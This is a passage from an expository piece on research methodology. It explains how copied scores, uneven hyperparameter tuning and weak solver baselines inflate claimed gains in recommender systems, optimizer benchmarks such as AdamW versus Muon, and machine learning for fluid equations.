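A researcher who downloaded the last of these could report in good faith that GRU4Rec scored 0.044, less than a tenth of what it can achieve. Hidasi has an interest in GRU4Rec doing well, and the comparison somewhat favors the official program. Hidasi and Czapp used that program to choose the settings, then applied them to the other versions, which might have done better with their own. But uneven tuning can hardly explain gaps this large, and anyone can check the errors in the code.

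This defence is weaker against the two studies by Ferrari Dacrema's group, which used the inventors' own programs, but it shows why that precaution matters. In *Session-aware Recommendation*, Latifi, Mauro and Jannach (2020) also used the inventors' code. They tested five neural networks that combine a user's current visit with earlier ones, alongside simpler methods in a single framework. On all four datasets, the best results mostly came from simple extensions of older methods built for the current visit alone. Nearest-neighbour methods consistently beat the five networks, often without using the earlier visits.

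### Using the inventors' own scores

Researchers can also avoid treating a rival method unfairly by copying its published score and running only their own method. Rendle, Krichene and colleagues (2020) did this with NeuMF in *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited*. Matrix factorization combines a user's numbers with an item's using a fixed formula, whereas NeuMF learns the combination with a neural network. NeuMF's inventors had published their exact data splits and scoring code, so Rendle and colleagues could run matrix factorization on the same test and compare the result with NeuMF's published scores.

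Matrix factorization beat NeuMF at every model size and on every measure, with one exception on MovieLens. The copied NeuMF scores were probably too high, because NeuMF's inventors used the test set to decide when to stop training. That error strengthens the conclusion, since matrix factorization won despite it. If Rendle and colleagues had been arguing for NeuMF, the same scores would have been useless as evidence.

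They also printed scores from the rerun by Ferrari Dacrema's group, which did not have this error.

| Method | Who ran it | MovieLens 1M, hit rate at 10 | Pinterest, hit rate at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuMF | Ferrari Dacrema's group | 0.709 | 0.878 |
| iALS, a form of matrix factorization | Ferrari Dacrema's group | 0.711 | 0.876 |
| Matrix factorization | Rendle and colleagues | 0.729 | 0.890 |

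In the first rerun, the two approaches performed about equally well. Specialists in matrix factorization then got clearly better results from a closely related model, so even critics who were looking for weak baselines had underestimated this baseline.

### Copying among graph recommenders

Graph recommenders, which treat users and items as points in a network, have a clearer record of who copied from whom. Anelli, Malitesta and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Myth of Graph Collaborative Filtering*, traced the copying through the papers on six well-known methods. The first, the NGCF paper, trained all its baselines from scratch. The DGCF paper took some of its scores from the NGCF paper. The LightGCN, SGL and UltraGCN papers also copied some scores and trained the remaining baselines, and the GFCF paper reused the results in the LightGCN paper. Authors often justified the copying by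 saying they had used the same data and splits, and some had worked on more than one of the papers.

The justification largely held up, since Anelli and colleagues reran all six methods and replicated the published results. But copying scores, even accurately, had carried forward an incomplete list of baselines. Five of the six papers included only one to three methods from outside the graph family. When the researchers added four strong older ones, RP³β came second on Yelp 2018, one of the three datasets that most of these papers share.

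A score can't be copied safely from a paper that doesn't specify which data it used and how the data were split. Since 2020, the main conference on recommender systems has had a separate track for papers that repeat or support earlier work. In *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, Said and Bellogín (2026) reviewed 50 of these papers, 17 of which repeated a single earlier paper. The repeats usually changed the comparison, most often by adding or dropping methods, but kept much the same datasets. Of the 50 papers, 29 did not state how they had split their data, though some of these may not have needed to, since the track also accepts surveys and software. Others name a dataset only as "MovieLens", which comes in several sizes.

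### Relational learning

In relational learning, a program uses a database of linked tables to make predictions, such as whether a customer will buy again. Most researchers use RelBench, a benchmark with 21 such tasks, and many copy their baseline scores from earlier papers. In *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning*, Hayler, Flöge and colleagues (2026) argue that those scores are mostly not comparable, and admit that they had recently copied scores themselves "in pursuit of 'comparability'".

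They found three mismatches. The first is in which records a model may use to make a prediction. RelBench freezes the database at a fixed date, but some methods also used records added between that date and each prediction. This matters for only one of the seven databases, which covers Formula 1 races and has test dates spanning three to six years. On that database, applying RelBench's rule to one model lowered its AUC by more than ten points on two tasks and raised its error by over 40% on a third.

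The data had also changed. In early 2026 the maintainers corrected a task whose data leaked information about the future, and affected methods scored two to six points lower on the corrected version. Finally, the papers on two leading methods, RelGNN and RelGT, compared their own tuned models with copied scores for an untuned baseline.

Hayler and colleagues then ran the methods in one framework and used Elo ratings to compare the results with the published ones. Elo ratings summarize how often each method beats the others, and a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time.

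| Method | Elo from published scores | Elo from the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| RelGNN | 1949 | 1503 |
| RelGT | 1806 | 1605 |
| GraphSAGE, the usual neural baseline | 1691 | 1714 |
| LightGBM, a decision-tree baseline | 1324 | 1365 |

RelGNN should beat GraphSAGE on about 82% of tasks according to the published scores, but lose on about 77% according to the rerun. It is hard to know which to believe. The published RelGNN scores depend on settings from a grid of more than 25,000 combinations, and RelGNN's developers have not explained how they chose them. For the rerun, Hayler and colleagues tried only ten combinations, with a single random seed, and used a rewritten version of the program because the training code was not public. They also mostly work for Prior Labs, a company whose own method came first among the models tuned under the framework's standard rules. They disclose this conflict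 of interest and have published their code. The rerun is good evidence that the copied comparisons were unsound, but much weaker evidence that RelGNN is worse than GraphSAGE.

### When to copy, when to rerun and when to print both

Copying a published score is the better choice when the benchmark has a fixed split and public scoring code, and the score comes from the baseline's inventors or from a contest in which many people tried to improve it. Copying is also safe when the only known error favours the baseline and the new method still beats it.

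In most other cases the authors should rerun the baseline, starting from the inventors' code. Before moving it to a new dataset, they should try to reproduce a published score on the original one. If the inventors reported 0.71 and the rerun gives 0.70, the set-up probably works. If it gives 0.60, a low score on the new dataset would be weak evidence about the method.

When a rerun and a published score disagree on what should be the same test, authors should report both and state who produced each. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) puts the original and rerun results in separate parts of its table and marks in grey two baselines whose public code was missing. The new method should have to beat the higher of the two scores, unless the authors can point to a specific error in it, such as SpectralCF's faulty split.

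Before copying a score, researchers should check that each of the following matches their own experiment. If the source paper doesn't give enough detail to tell, they should treat the item as a mismatch.

- **Dataset:** the same version, including later corrections and any rule for dropping rare users or items.
- **Split:** the same files. A matching description is not enough.
- **Information:** the same cut-off date and the same extra data at the moment of prediction.
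- **Measure:** the same formula, list length and set of candidates. In NeuMF's test, each program picked the hidden item out of 101, which is far easier than finding it in a whole catalogue. MCRec's authors used a non-standard version of a common ranking measure without mentioning it.
- **Selection:** settings and stopping point chosen on validation data, never on the test set.
- **Tuning:** about as much effort as the new method received.
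- **Method:** the same variant, run from the inventors' code or from a version that reproduces their results.
- **Origin:** the paper whose authors actually ran the experiment, which may be several citations back. If they ran it as a baseline for their own method, look for a higher score elsewhere first.

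## Tuning the baseline as carefully as the new method

Researchers who rerun a baseline have to choose its hyperparameters. If they try more settings for the new method than for the baseline, the new method can score higher even when the two are equally good, because the best of many scores tends to be higher than the best of a few.

### The best of n trials

Suppose two methods are equally good. For both, the scores of randomly chosen settings follow a normal distribution with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 1. Researchers try some settings and keep the best one.

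| Settings tried | Average best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 |
| 5 | 81.2 |
| 10 | 81.5 |
| 20 | 81.9 |
| 100 | 82.5 |

If researchers try 100 settings for the new method and one for the baseline, the new method gains a false lead of 2.5 points on average. The first trials matter most, so giving the baseline 20 trials would cut this lead to 0.6 points. In the SMOTE study, which tried 294 configurations of the new method and two of SMOTE, the same assumptions give a false lead of about 2.3 standard deviations.

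Real scores rarely follow a bell curve. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, give a formula that works for any distribution, as long as researchers pick the settings at random:

$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v \left( P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n \right)$$

Here $V$ is the score of one random setting and $V_n^*$ is the best score in $n$ trials. The term $P(V \le v)^n$ is the chance that all $n$ trials score $v$ or less, so the bracket is the chance that the best score is exactly $v$. Researchers can estimate these chances from trials they have already run. Suppose four settings scored 70, 72, 75 and 79. One trial would score 74 on average. For two trials, the chances that the best score is 70, 72, 75 or 79 are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, so the best score averages 75.9. This estimate is slightly low because the formula allows the same setting to come up twice. Counting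 only pairs of different settings gives 76.5.

Dodge and colleagues recommend plotting this average against the number of trials, because the better method can depend on the budget. They ran 50 random trials each for logistic regression and a neural network on classifying sentences by sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than ten trials, and the neural network did with more. This can happen whenever one method has a lower average but more variable scores. For example, a second method that averages 79 with a standard deviation of 2 would trail the method in the table after one trial but lead by about half a point after ten.

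The same study compared three ways of giving a text classifier information about words. With less than two hours for tuning and training, a fixed list of numbers for each word worked best. With about six hours to a day, adding the output of ELMo, a pretrained language network, without retraining the network worked best. With ten days, also retraining ELMo for the task worked better. A paper that recommends one of the three without stating its time budget may therefore mislead readers who have more or less time. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language processing conference, and none included everything they recommend reporting.

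### When the score that picks a setting is also the score reported

Researchers normally choose settings on validation data, which are examples kept out of both the training set and the test set. A setting can score highest because it is better or because it was lucky with those examples. If a model is right 80% of the time, its score on 1,600 validation examples varies by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Chance affects comparisons between settings less when all of them are scored on the same examples, because the resulting models tend to get the same ones wrong.

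If scores follow bell curves, the winning setting should keep only the real part of its lead on new data:

$$\text{expected new score} = \text{average} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{real}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{real}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{luck}}^2} \times (\text{best validation score} - \text{average})$$

One variance measures how much scores vary because of real differences between settings, and the other measures how much they vary because of luck. In the example above, the best of ten trials scores 81.5. On new data, that setting should score about 81.5 if all the variance comes from real differences, 80.8 if half of it comes from luck, and 80 if all of it comes from luck.

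Reporting a score from a separate test set removes the part of the validation score that came from luck, but it doesn't correct for unequal tuning. If some settings are truly better than others, a method with 100 trials will still have a better setting than a method with one. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) found this in experiments where validation scores predicted test scores well. Its simulations showed that training more models raised the expected test score of the model selected on validation data. Papers usually do not report how many models their authors trained.

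The same bias arises when researchers search for a good prompt for a language model. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call it the winner's curse. To correct for it, they fix a shortlist of prompts after the search, then repeatedly split a separate pool of questions into two parts. They use one part to decide how much weight each prompt gets and the other to compute the scores they report. In tests on MMLU-Pro, a question-answering benchmark, the winning prompt's own score could be too optimistic, and reporting it could change the conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default.

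### Ten rivals of AdamW

Researchers have found gains in several fields that came from uneven tuning. Dodge and colleagues cite work by Melis and others, first released in 2017, to show that heavier tuning alone can sometimes produce an improvement. In 2020 Musgrave and colleagues examined metric learning, which trains a network to give similar images similar lists of numbers. Papers had reported years of progress over the standard method, contrastive loss, but old and new methods performed almost equally well when both were tuned carefully. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues estimate that researchers lost more than four years of work as a result. They warn that authors can still claim to have tuned a baseline after searching only a tiny range of values.

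The most detailed evidence concerns optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. Most developers of language models use AdamW, which changes each weight $w$ at every step by the rule

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon} - \eta \lambda w$$

The gradient shows how the model's error would change if the weight changed. In the formula, $m$ is a running average of recent gradients, $v$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The learning rate is $\eta$, and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. If the gradient stays at 0.01, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ are both 0.01, and the weight changes by about $\eta$ at each step. The change is still about $\eta$ if the gradient stays at 5, so a poor learning rate slows the whole run.

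Many papers have introduced optimizers claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them and found that several earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe. For a model with about 100 million parameters, that recipe uses a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW almost twice as fast, a gain as large as the speedups claimed for most of the new optimizers. In one of the study's searches, the best peak learning rate for a model with 130 million parameters was 0.008.

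The team tuned all eleven optimizers in three phases. It measured training length in multiples of the "Chinchilla" amount, about 20 tokens of text per parameter.

1. In the first phase, the researchers searched every hyperparameter for six combinations of model size and training length. They started near the values in each optimizer's original paper and changed one hyperparameter at a time. They kept a change if it lowered the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by more than 0.003, and stopped when no single change helped. For AdamW on the smallest model, raising the learning rate more slowly at the start lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282. Using less text per step then lowered it to 3.263.
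2. Most hyperparameters either had little effect or kept the same best value as models grew. In the second phase, the researchers searched only the others, for six more combinations. AdamW had four that needed retuning (learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size), while Muon, one of the rivals, had only the learning rate.
3. A full search for every optimizer at 1.2 billion parameters would have cost too much. The researchers instead predicted the best value of each remaining hyperparameter with the formula $h(N, D) = \alpha N^{-A} D^{-B} + \beta$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the amount of training text. They fitted the other four numbers to the twelve earlier combinations.

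The speedup is the amount of text AdamW would need to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the rival needed. If a rival gets there with 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 14 billion, the speedup is 1.4. No rival's speedup over the tuned AdamW exceeded about 1.4. Speedups were largest for the smallest models and fell to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon no longer did better than AdamW on other tests. After the longest runs, it averaged 66.98 across ten of them, compared with 67.15 for AdamW.

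The ranking also changed during training. Researchers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and the loss curves of different optimizers can then cross several times. In a later benchmark, *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues, 2026), the Schedule-Free optimizer, which keeps its learning rate constant, had the best score on a text dataset at every check between steps 7,500 and 25,500. The other six optimizers then lowered their learning rates, and all of them finished ahead of it.

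The ranking of methods can also depend on the length of the training run. In Wen and colleagues' tests, Muon was the best alternative to the baseline at one to four times the Chinchilla amount of training data, but SOAP and another optimizer, Kron, did better at eight times. Tuning only on short runs can therefore favour the wrong method, even if every method gets the same budget.

### Disagreements about the new optimizers

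Muon and SOAP use the structure of a network's weight matrices, which AdamW ignores. Muon rescales the update to a whole matrix so that no single direction dominates. SOAP rotates the matrix into more convenient coordinates before applying an update like AdamW's. In Wen and colleagues' study, optimizers that use matrix structure beat those that treat each weight separately.

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) reached a different ranking after training 2,900 models, using about 30,000 hours of processor time. On its largest models, with 720 million parameters, the clear leaders were AdEMAMix and MARS, two modifications of AdamW. AdEMAMix adds a slower running average of gradients, and MARS corrects each gradient to reduce its noise. Wen and colleagues had found MARS slower than Muon and had not tested AdEMAMix.

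Wen and colleagues suspect that batch size, the amount of text used in each step, explains most of the difference. A small batch gives a noisy gradient, which should favour optimizers that reduce noise. The other team did most of its tuning with batches of about 16,000 to 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000.

This explanation fits AdEMAMix better than MARS. Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did poorly with their smallest batches and improved as batches grew. It came second on the largest models, where each batch held a million tokens. Wen and colleagues mention another difference, the choice of learning rate, which may matter more at that size. Semenov and colleagues used values of 0.001 to 0.002, partly carried over from smaller models. Wen and colleagues searched more widely and generally found 0.004 to 0.008 better. They also tuned separate learning rates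 for two parts of the model when using Muon. Neither team has rerun the other's tests with these choices matched, so the cause remains uncertain.

A small tuning error can greatly change a measured speedup. If the loss is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is the computing used, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 40% in computing. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, make this calculation and argue that bad settings explain why the advantage of Muon and SOAP had seemed to shrink. They worked out how learning rates and weight decay should change as a network gets wider and deeper. With those rules, Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly disappeared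 when the rules were wrong.

If they are right, the new method was the poorly tuned one in the largest comparisons. Wen and colleagues did not rule this out. They checked their third-phase formula with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, and its predictions came within 0.003 of the best loss, but they did this only for AdamW. The evidence that AdamW was well tuned at that size is therefore stronger than the evidence that Muon was.

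*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, also suggests that the decline is avoidable. It introduces Hyperball, a modification that keeps the size of each weight matrix and each update constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW would need 20% to 30% more text to match Muon with Hyperball, but only about 10% more to match ordinary Muon. The gain with Hyperball grew with longer training. Hyperball also makes tuning easier, since the best learning rate varied only 1.4-fold across model sizes, compared with two- to fourfold without it. The team also reports a lower loss than AdamW's at 8 billion parameters, but this is weaker evidence because they chose the settings for both runs by hand.

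In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA trained larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and found that Muon and SOAP both consistently beat AdamW. They transferred learning rates between optimizers by matching the typical size of their updates, which takes much less compute than a separate search for each. Qiu and colleagues consider this rule incorrect for widening a network. The results are good evidence that the new optimizers work at scale, but they are less useful for measuring how much the optimizers improve on a fully tuned AdamW.

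All of these comparisons are based on the amount of text or the number of training steps. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, also compared optimizers by training time. They tried 23 settings each for Muon and AdamW on each of four tasks, then trained the best setting for each from five matched starting points. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs when both optimizers had seen the same data. When both had the same training time, Muon still won on images, but AdamW's average loss on language was 3% to 7% lower. The optimizer's calculations took more than half of the training time with Muon, compared with less than a tenth with AdamW.

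The models were tiny, with at most 34 million parameters, and the researchers used Muon's basic reference code on one processor. Wen and colleagues point to work that reduces the overhead per step to under 10%, so the result on language may not hold for large models with better code. The researchers also tuned each optimizer for how well it learned per unit of data, and tuning for time might have led to different settings.

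The study by Akhtar and colleagues also shows that a researcher who tries only one setting for each optimizer would underestimate Muon more than AdamW. With one setting picked at random from the 23, the average loss was above the best available by 7.5% for AdamW and 13.7% for Muon. With ten settings, the gaps were 0.1% and 0.7%.

Bolatov and colleagues extended the comparison to diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into text, molecules or images. On each task, they gave seven optimizers the same number of tuning trials, either 50 or 100, at a fifth of the full training length. They then retrained each optimizer's best configuration at full length with three seeds and reported only its final score. Retraining reduces the effect of luck in a single run, but it cannot remove luck in the evaluation examples. Tuned AdamW lost by a clear margin on two of the four tasks. On one, a set of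 news sentences, Muon's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 61.6, against AdamW's 68.2. On the other, three rivals beat AdamW by at most 0.3%.

### Untuned baselines on The Well

The optimizer studies required thousands of runs, but a much smaller search is sometimes enough to show that a baseline is weak. The Well is a collection of physics simulations covering 16 subjects, such as fluids and exploding stars, and the task is to predict a simulation's next state. The Well reported scores for several neural networks, each trained for at most 12 hours with little or no tuning. It explicitly presented these scores as examples, but later papers used them as baselines.

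Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, retuned one of these methods, the Tucker-factorized Fourier neural operator (TFNO). A Fourier neural operator breaks a physical field into waves, adjusts the longer ones using learned numbers, and adds them back together. The "Tucker" version compresses those learned numbers. The researchers kept the 12-hour limit and tried tens of configurations per dataset. They also gave their models only the latest state of the simulation, while the published versions could use up to four. They measured error as

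$$\text{VRMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{average of } (y - \hat{y})^2}{\text{variance of } y}}$$

where $y$ is the true value and $\hat{y}$ the prediction. Always predicting the average scores exactly 1, and lower is better. The retuned TFNO beat both published neural operators on 15 of 17 tasks. The table shows some of the results. A ratio above 1 means that the published method had a larger error than the retuned one.

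| Task | Retuned error | Published TFNO error ÷ retuned error | Best published error of any method ÷ retuned error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fluid above a light one | 0.133 | over 75 | over 75 |
| Shallow water on a planet | 0.003 | 27.1 | 27.1 |
| Sound waves in a maze | 0.023 | 22.1 | 0.7 |
| Turbulent layer of gas, two dimensions | 0.221 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Outer layers of a red supergiant star | 0.031 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

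All four published methods had errors above 10 on the first task, more than ten times the error from predicting the average. Including that trivial predictor in the table would have shown that something was wrong. The new scores in the last column don't show which kind of network is better. On sound waves, for example, a published convolutional network still beats the retuned TFNO, but nobody has given that network the same tuning.

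The study's code appears under the same project as the neural operator software, so the researchers may have an interest in good results for the method. They used one seed per configuration, so the smallest gains could be luck, but luck can hardly explain a 20-fold reduction in error. Seven of the 17 final runs were also still improving when they reached the time limit, and on one dataset, extending the limit to 36 hours reduced the error by a further factor of 4.7.

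### What equal tuning can mean

Giving both methods identical settings does not tune them equally. Wen and colleagues found that the Lion optimizer worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW needed about 0.1. Using either value for both would handicap one of them. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) makes the same point about running a new optimizer with AdamW's settings. Researchers can instead give each method the same number of tuning trials, the same computing time or the same search procedure, or leave both untuned.

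The number of trials is the easiest budget to state and check, and the formula for the best of $n$ trials applies directly if the search is random. The AlgoPerf competition, for instance, allows each entrant 20 trials in its main category, and *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) leaves the range of settings to the entrant. But the same number of trials can cover very different shares of the possible settings. Twenty trials can cover all nine combinations of two hyperparameters with three values each, but only 8% of the 243 combinations of five such hyperparameters. The range of values searched also matters, because authors know where good values lie for their own method but may have to guess for the baseline.

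Equal computing time better reflects the resources a user spends. A method that trains in an hour gets ten times as many trials as one that takes ten hours, which is reasonable if the claim is about getting a good result with little computing time. But the result then depends on the hardware and the quality of the code, as it did for Muon. A time limit can also favour configurations that improve quickly over ones that would eventually do better. On The Well, 12 hours allowed between 4 and 596 passes through the training data, depending on the task and configuration.

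Another option is to give every method the same search procedure and continue until it stops finding improvements, as Wen and colleagues did in their first phase. The number of trials may then differ, because some methods take longer to tune. This option suits the claim that one method can reach a better score than another. It leaves the least room for a neglected baseline, but it also takes the most compute. A search that changes one hyperparameter at a time can still miss a better combination. If a higher learning rate helps only together with a lower weight decay, the search will test each change separately and reject both.

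Testing without any tuning shows what users get from the default settings, which many people never change. It takes almost no effort and prevents uneven tuning, provided that the inventors of both methods fixed their defaults before seeing the test. This condition usually fails in a methods paper, because the researchers developed the new method's defaults while working on the same benchmarks. The old method's defaults may come from a different kind of data, or from a recipe as poor as the one for AdamW.

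For most papers that claim a better score, a sensible minimum is to tune the baseline with the same search procedure as the new method and at least as many trials, including those run while the new method was being developed. Authors rarely count these earlier trials, but each one gave them a chance to keep a better version. If they can't reconstruct the number, they can give the baseline a generous search and report its best score so far after each trial. If that score has levelled off, searching the same range further would probably change little.

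*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) advises researchers to choose the kind of budget before they know which method wins. Researchers who choose afterwards could compare methods by data, steps and time, then report only the comparison that favours their own. The survey also advises stating how much compute each method's tuning received. *Navigating LLM Valley* lists nine things to tune for AdamW, including the learning rate, its schedule and the numerical precision, so readers learn little from "we tuned the baseline" unless the paper also gives the ranges searched.

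With those ranges, a reviewer can quickly check whether the best value lies at the end of its range, in which case a better one may lie beyond it. Bolatov and colleagues widened the range and searched again when this happened, but they report that ten of their final choices still lay at an edge. If the learning rate chosen for a baseline is the highest one tried, researchers should try a higher one before claiming that their method beats the baseline.

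## Holding accuracy, time and computing cost equal

Even after careful tuning, two methods usually differ in both accuracy and the amount of computation they use. A method that is more accurate and uses less computation is better. When one method is more accurate but the other uses less computation, calling either one "faster" or "better" means little until they are compared at equal accuracy or with equal computation.

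Fluid simulations show the problem clearly, because a numerical solver can trade accuracy for speed by using a coarser grid. The solver divides space into cells and time into steps, then approximates the equations in each cell at each step. In two dimensions, doubling the cell width cuts the number of cells to a quarter and usually allows steps twice as long, so the run takes about an eighth of the time.

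Suppose a team trains a neural network on the output of a fine-grained solver, with these invented results.

| Method | Time (seconds) | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Solver, fine grid | 100 | 0.06 |
| Neural network | 1 | 2 |
| Same solver, coarse grid | 0.5 | 2 |

The network is 100 times as fast as the solver that produced its training data, but at equal accuracy it takes twice as long. The network has a 2% error and takes one second. The solver can reach the same error in half a second with cells about six times as wide. The solver is also more accurate if both methods get one second, because it could use a grid slightly finer than that coarse one. This would cut its error to about 1.3% if error shrinks with the square of the cell width.

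### Sixty weak baselines in 76 papers

McGreivy and Hakim propose two rules for comparing learned programs with numerical solvers. Under the equal-accuracy rule, authors must coarsen the solver until it matches the network in either accuracy or running time, or show that any coarser run would be less accurate than the network. Under the efficient-solver rule, they must use a numerical method that works well for the equation being solved. Authors need to follow both rules, because an inefficient solver is slow at any accuracy.

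To see how often researchers follow these rules, McGreivy and Hakim looked for every paper that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared the method's speed with a numerical solver's. They searched the publications of 258 researchers and every paper that cited either of two well-known ones, which gave them 358 candidates. When they stopped in April 2023, 82 papers had qualified. Of these, 76 claimed to beat the solver, four reported losing to it, and two had mixed results.

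Of the 76 papers that claimed a win, 60 relied on a weak baseline. Of those, 25 used an inefficient solver, and the definite fault in the other 35 was a comparison at unequal accuracy. Two more papers were doubtful and 14 were sound. The sound papers tended to report smaller gains.

When McGreivy and Hakim couldn't tell whether a paper had followed a rule, they counted it as passing, so they may have missed some weak baselines. They were stricter about abstracts. They failed three papers whose abstracts reported a win over a weak solver, even though each paper later described tests of a stronger one.

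### Ten comparisons run again

A learned method that beat a weak baseline might also have beaten a strong one. To check this, McGreivy and Hakim reran comparisons from ten papers, mostly highly cited ones on one- and two-dimensional problems in simple shapes.

McGreivy and Hakim reran a comparison involving a physics-informed DeepONet, a neural network that learns to solve a whole family of equations. The original paper reported that the network solved Burgers' equation, a simple model of how waves in a fluid steepen, up to 1,000 times as fast as a conventional solver. That solver was efficient, but the paper ran it at much higher accuracy than the network could reach. McGreivy and Hakim used a standard method with only 100 grid points, which had an error of 1% and took 0.42 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, more than ten times as fast as the network. On a graphics processor (GPU), the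 same method solved 1,000 equations in 12 milliseconds and was again about ten times as fast.

Another rerun involved a solver for Poisson's equation, which gives the pressure in a fluid, among other things. The solver improves its answer in repeated steps, and the researchers who developed it had used a neural network to learn better steps. They reported a two- to threefold speed-up at equal accuracy, as the rule requires. Their baseline was the fastest of several methods they had tried in FEniCS, a general-purpose software package, but it took almost 20 seconds on a grid of 256 × 256 points. McGreivy and Hakim solved a problem of the same size directly in 12 milliseconds, which made the learned solver about 1,000 times slower than this new baseline. The researchers had evidently tried to find a good baseline, but they didn't know something that specialists in numerical methods do: the method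 they chose, a type of multigrid, is excellent for large problems, but small ones are quicker to solve directly.

The table shows these two reruns and five others.

| Learned method | Problem | Published result | Result against a stronger solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-informed DeepONet | Burgers' equation | Up to 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Learned iterative solver | Poisson's equation | 2–3 times faster | 1,000 times slower |
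| Message-passing network | Burgers' and wave equations | Faster and more accurate | 1,000 times slower |
| Learned correction to a solver | Two-dimensional flow | 40–80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Fourier neural operator | Two-dimensional flow | Up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Physics-informed neural operator | Slow two-dimensional flow | About 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
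| Learned discretization | Burgers' equation | 4–8 times fewer grid points | 2–4 times fewer |

The learned method lost seven of the ten reruns. In nine of the ten, the stronger solver was at least 100 times as fast as the one in the original paper.

In the last three rows, the learned method still won. For the two neural operators, most of the published advantage came from running the solver on a needlessly fine grid. The flow was so smooth that a better solver matched the accuracy of the physics-informed version on a three-by-three grid. The Fourier neural operator's sevenfold lead may be partly due to hardware, since the network ran on a GPU and the solver on a laptop CPU. The learned discretization kept about half of its advantage, though that comparison counted grid points instead of measuring time. All three papers are among the 60 with weak baselines, so the 79% is the share of papers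 that made poor comparisons, and it is unknown how many of the learned methods would lose a good one.

### Failures that went unreported

McGreivy and Hakim also looked for evidence that researchers leave out bad results. In a sample of 232 abstracts from the field that mentioned results, 220 gave only positive results, 12 gave both positive and negative results, and none gave only negative results.

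McGreivy and Hakim then examined papers on physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which represent the solution to an equation as a neural network and train it until it nearly satisfies the equation. This usually takes hours or days, while a standard solver needs minutes at most. They found 60 PINN papers that used a standard solver to check accuracy, so their authors must have noticed how much faster it was. Only seven compared the speeds anywhere in the text, and only five did so in the abstract. In contrast, 61 of the 76 papers that claimed a win mentioned it in the abstract.

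This contrast arises partly because a paper could enter the group of 76 only if it compared speeds. Seven out of 60 is still good evidence of selective reporting, because authors had the unfavourable timing and usually left it out.

In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, McGreivy describes contributing to the problem. As a doctoral student, McGreivy tried PINNs on equations from plasma physics, and no amount of tuning produced a decent solution to the slightly harder ones. The only public record of this work was a poster at an obscure conference. A friend at another university had also failed to get good results. McGreivy adds that the inventors of PINNs had seen settings that worked well for one equation fail on another, but their paper showed no failures.

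### Replies from the criticised authors

McGreivy and Hakim emailed each reviewed paper's authors and received 15 replies about 23 papers. Seven agreed and suggested improvements, two supplied information, and six disagreed. The replies led to changes in seven table entries.

Two of the criticised authors also responded in public. Stephan Hoyer of Google, who co-wrote the paper on the learned correction, had switched to weather and climate research and called the review "a nice summary of why I moved on". Hoyer's team had already found that a stronger solver removed the advantage. Johannes Brandstetter co-wrote the paper on the message-passing network and later co-founded a company that sells AI-driven physics simulations. In *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers*, Brandstetter (2024) accepts that fair comparison has been a challenge and calls for harder test problems.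 According to McGreivy, Brandstetter also argued that learned methods might do better on complex industrial problems than on the simple ones in the review.

This last argument is reasonable, since simple shapes and smooth flows suit standard solvers very well. In *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, Huang and Stuart (2026) tested it on three problems of increasing complexity. Stuart had co-written the original Fourier neural operator paper, so the study partly re-examined earlier claims. They ran the solvers and a modified Fourier neural operator at several levels of accuracy and plotted the computation required against the error.

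The networks were faster at low to moderate accuracy on all three problems, and the solvers were better at high accuracy. On the simplest problem, water seeping through porous ground, the network's error stopped falling at about 0.5% however much data or capacity it had, while the solver could go well below that on a finer grid. The most industrial problem was air flow around a car. On a mesh of 22 million cells, the standard solver took 31 minutes on 256 processor cores and still had an error of about 12% in the pressure on the car's surface. The network had a similar average error and avoided most of that work by predicting only the surface pressure. The two errors are only roughly comparable, because Huang and Stuart measured them against different reference simulations. The network was also much less accurate on some cars than on others.

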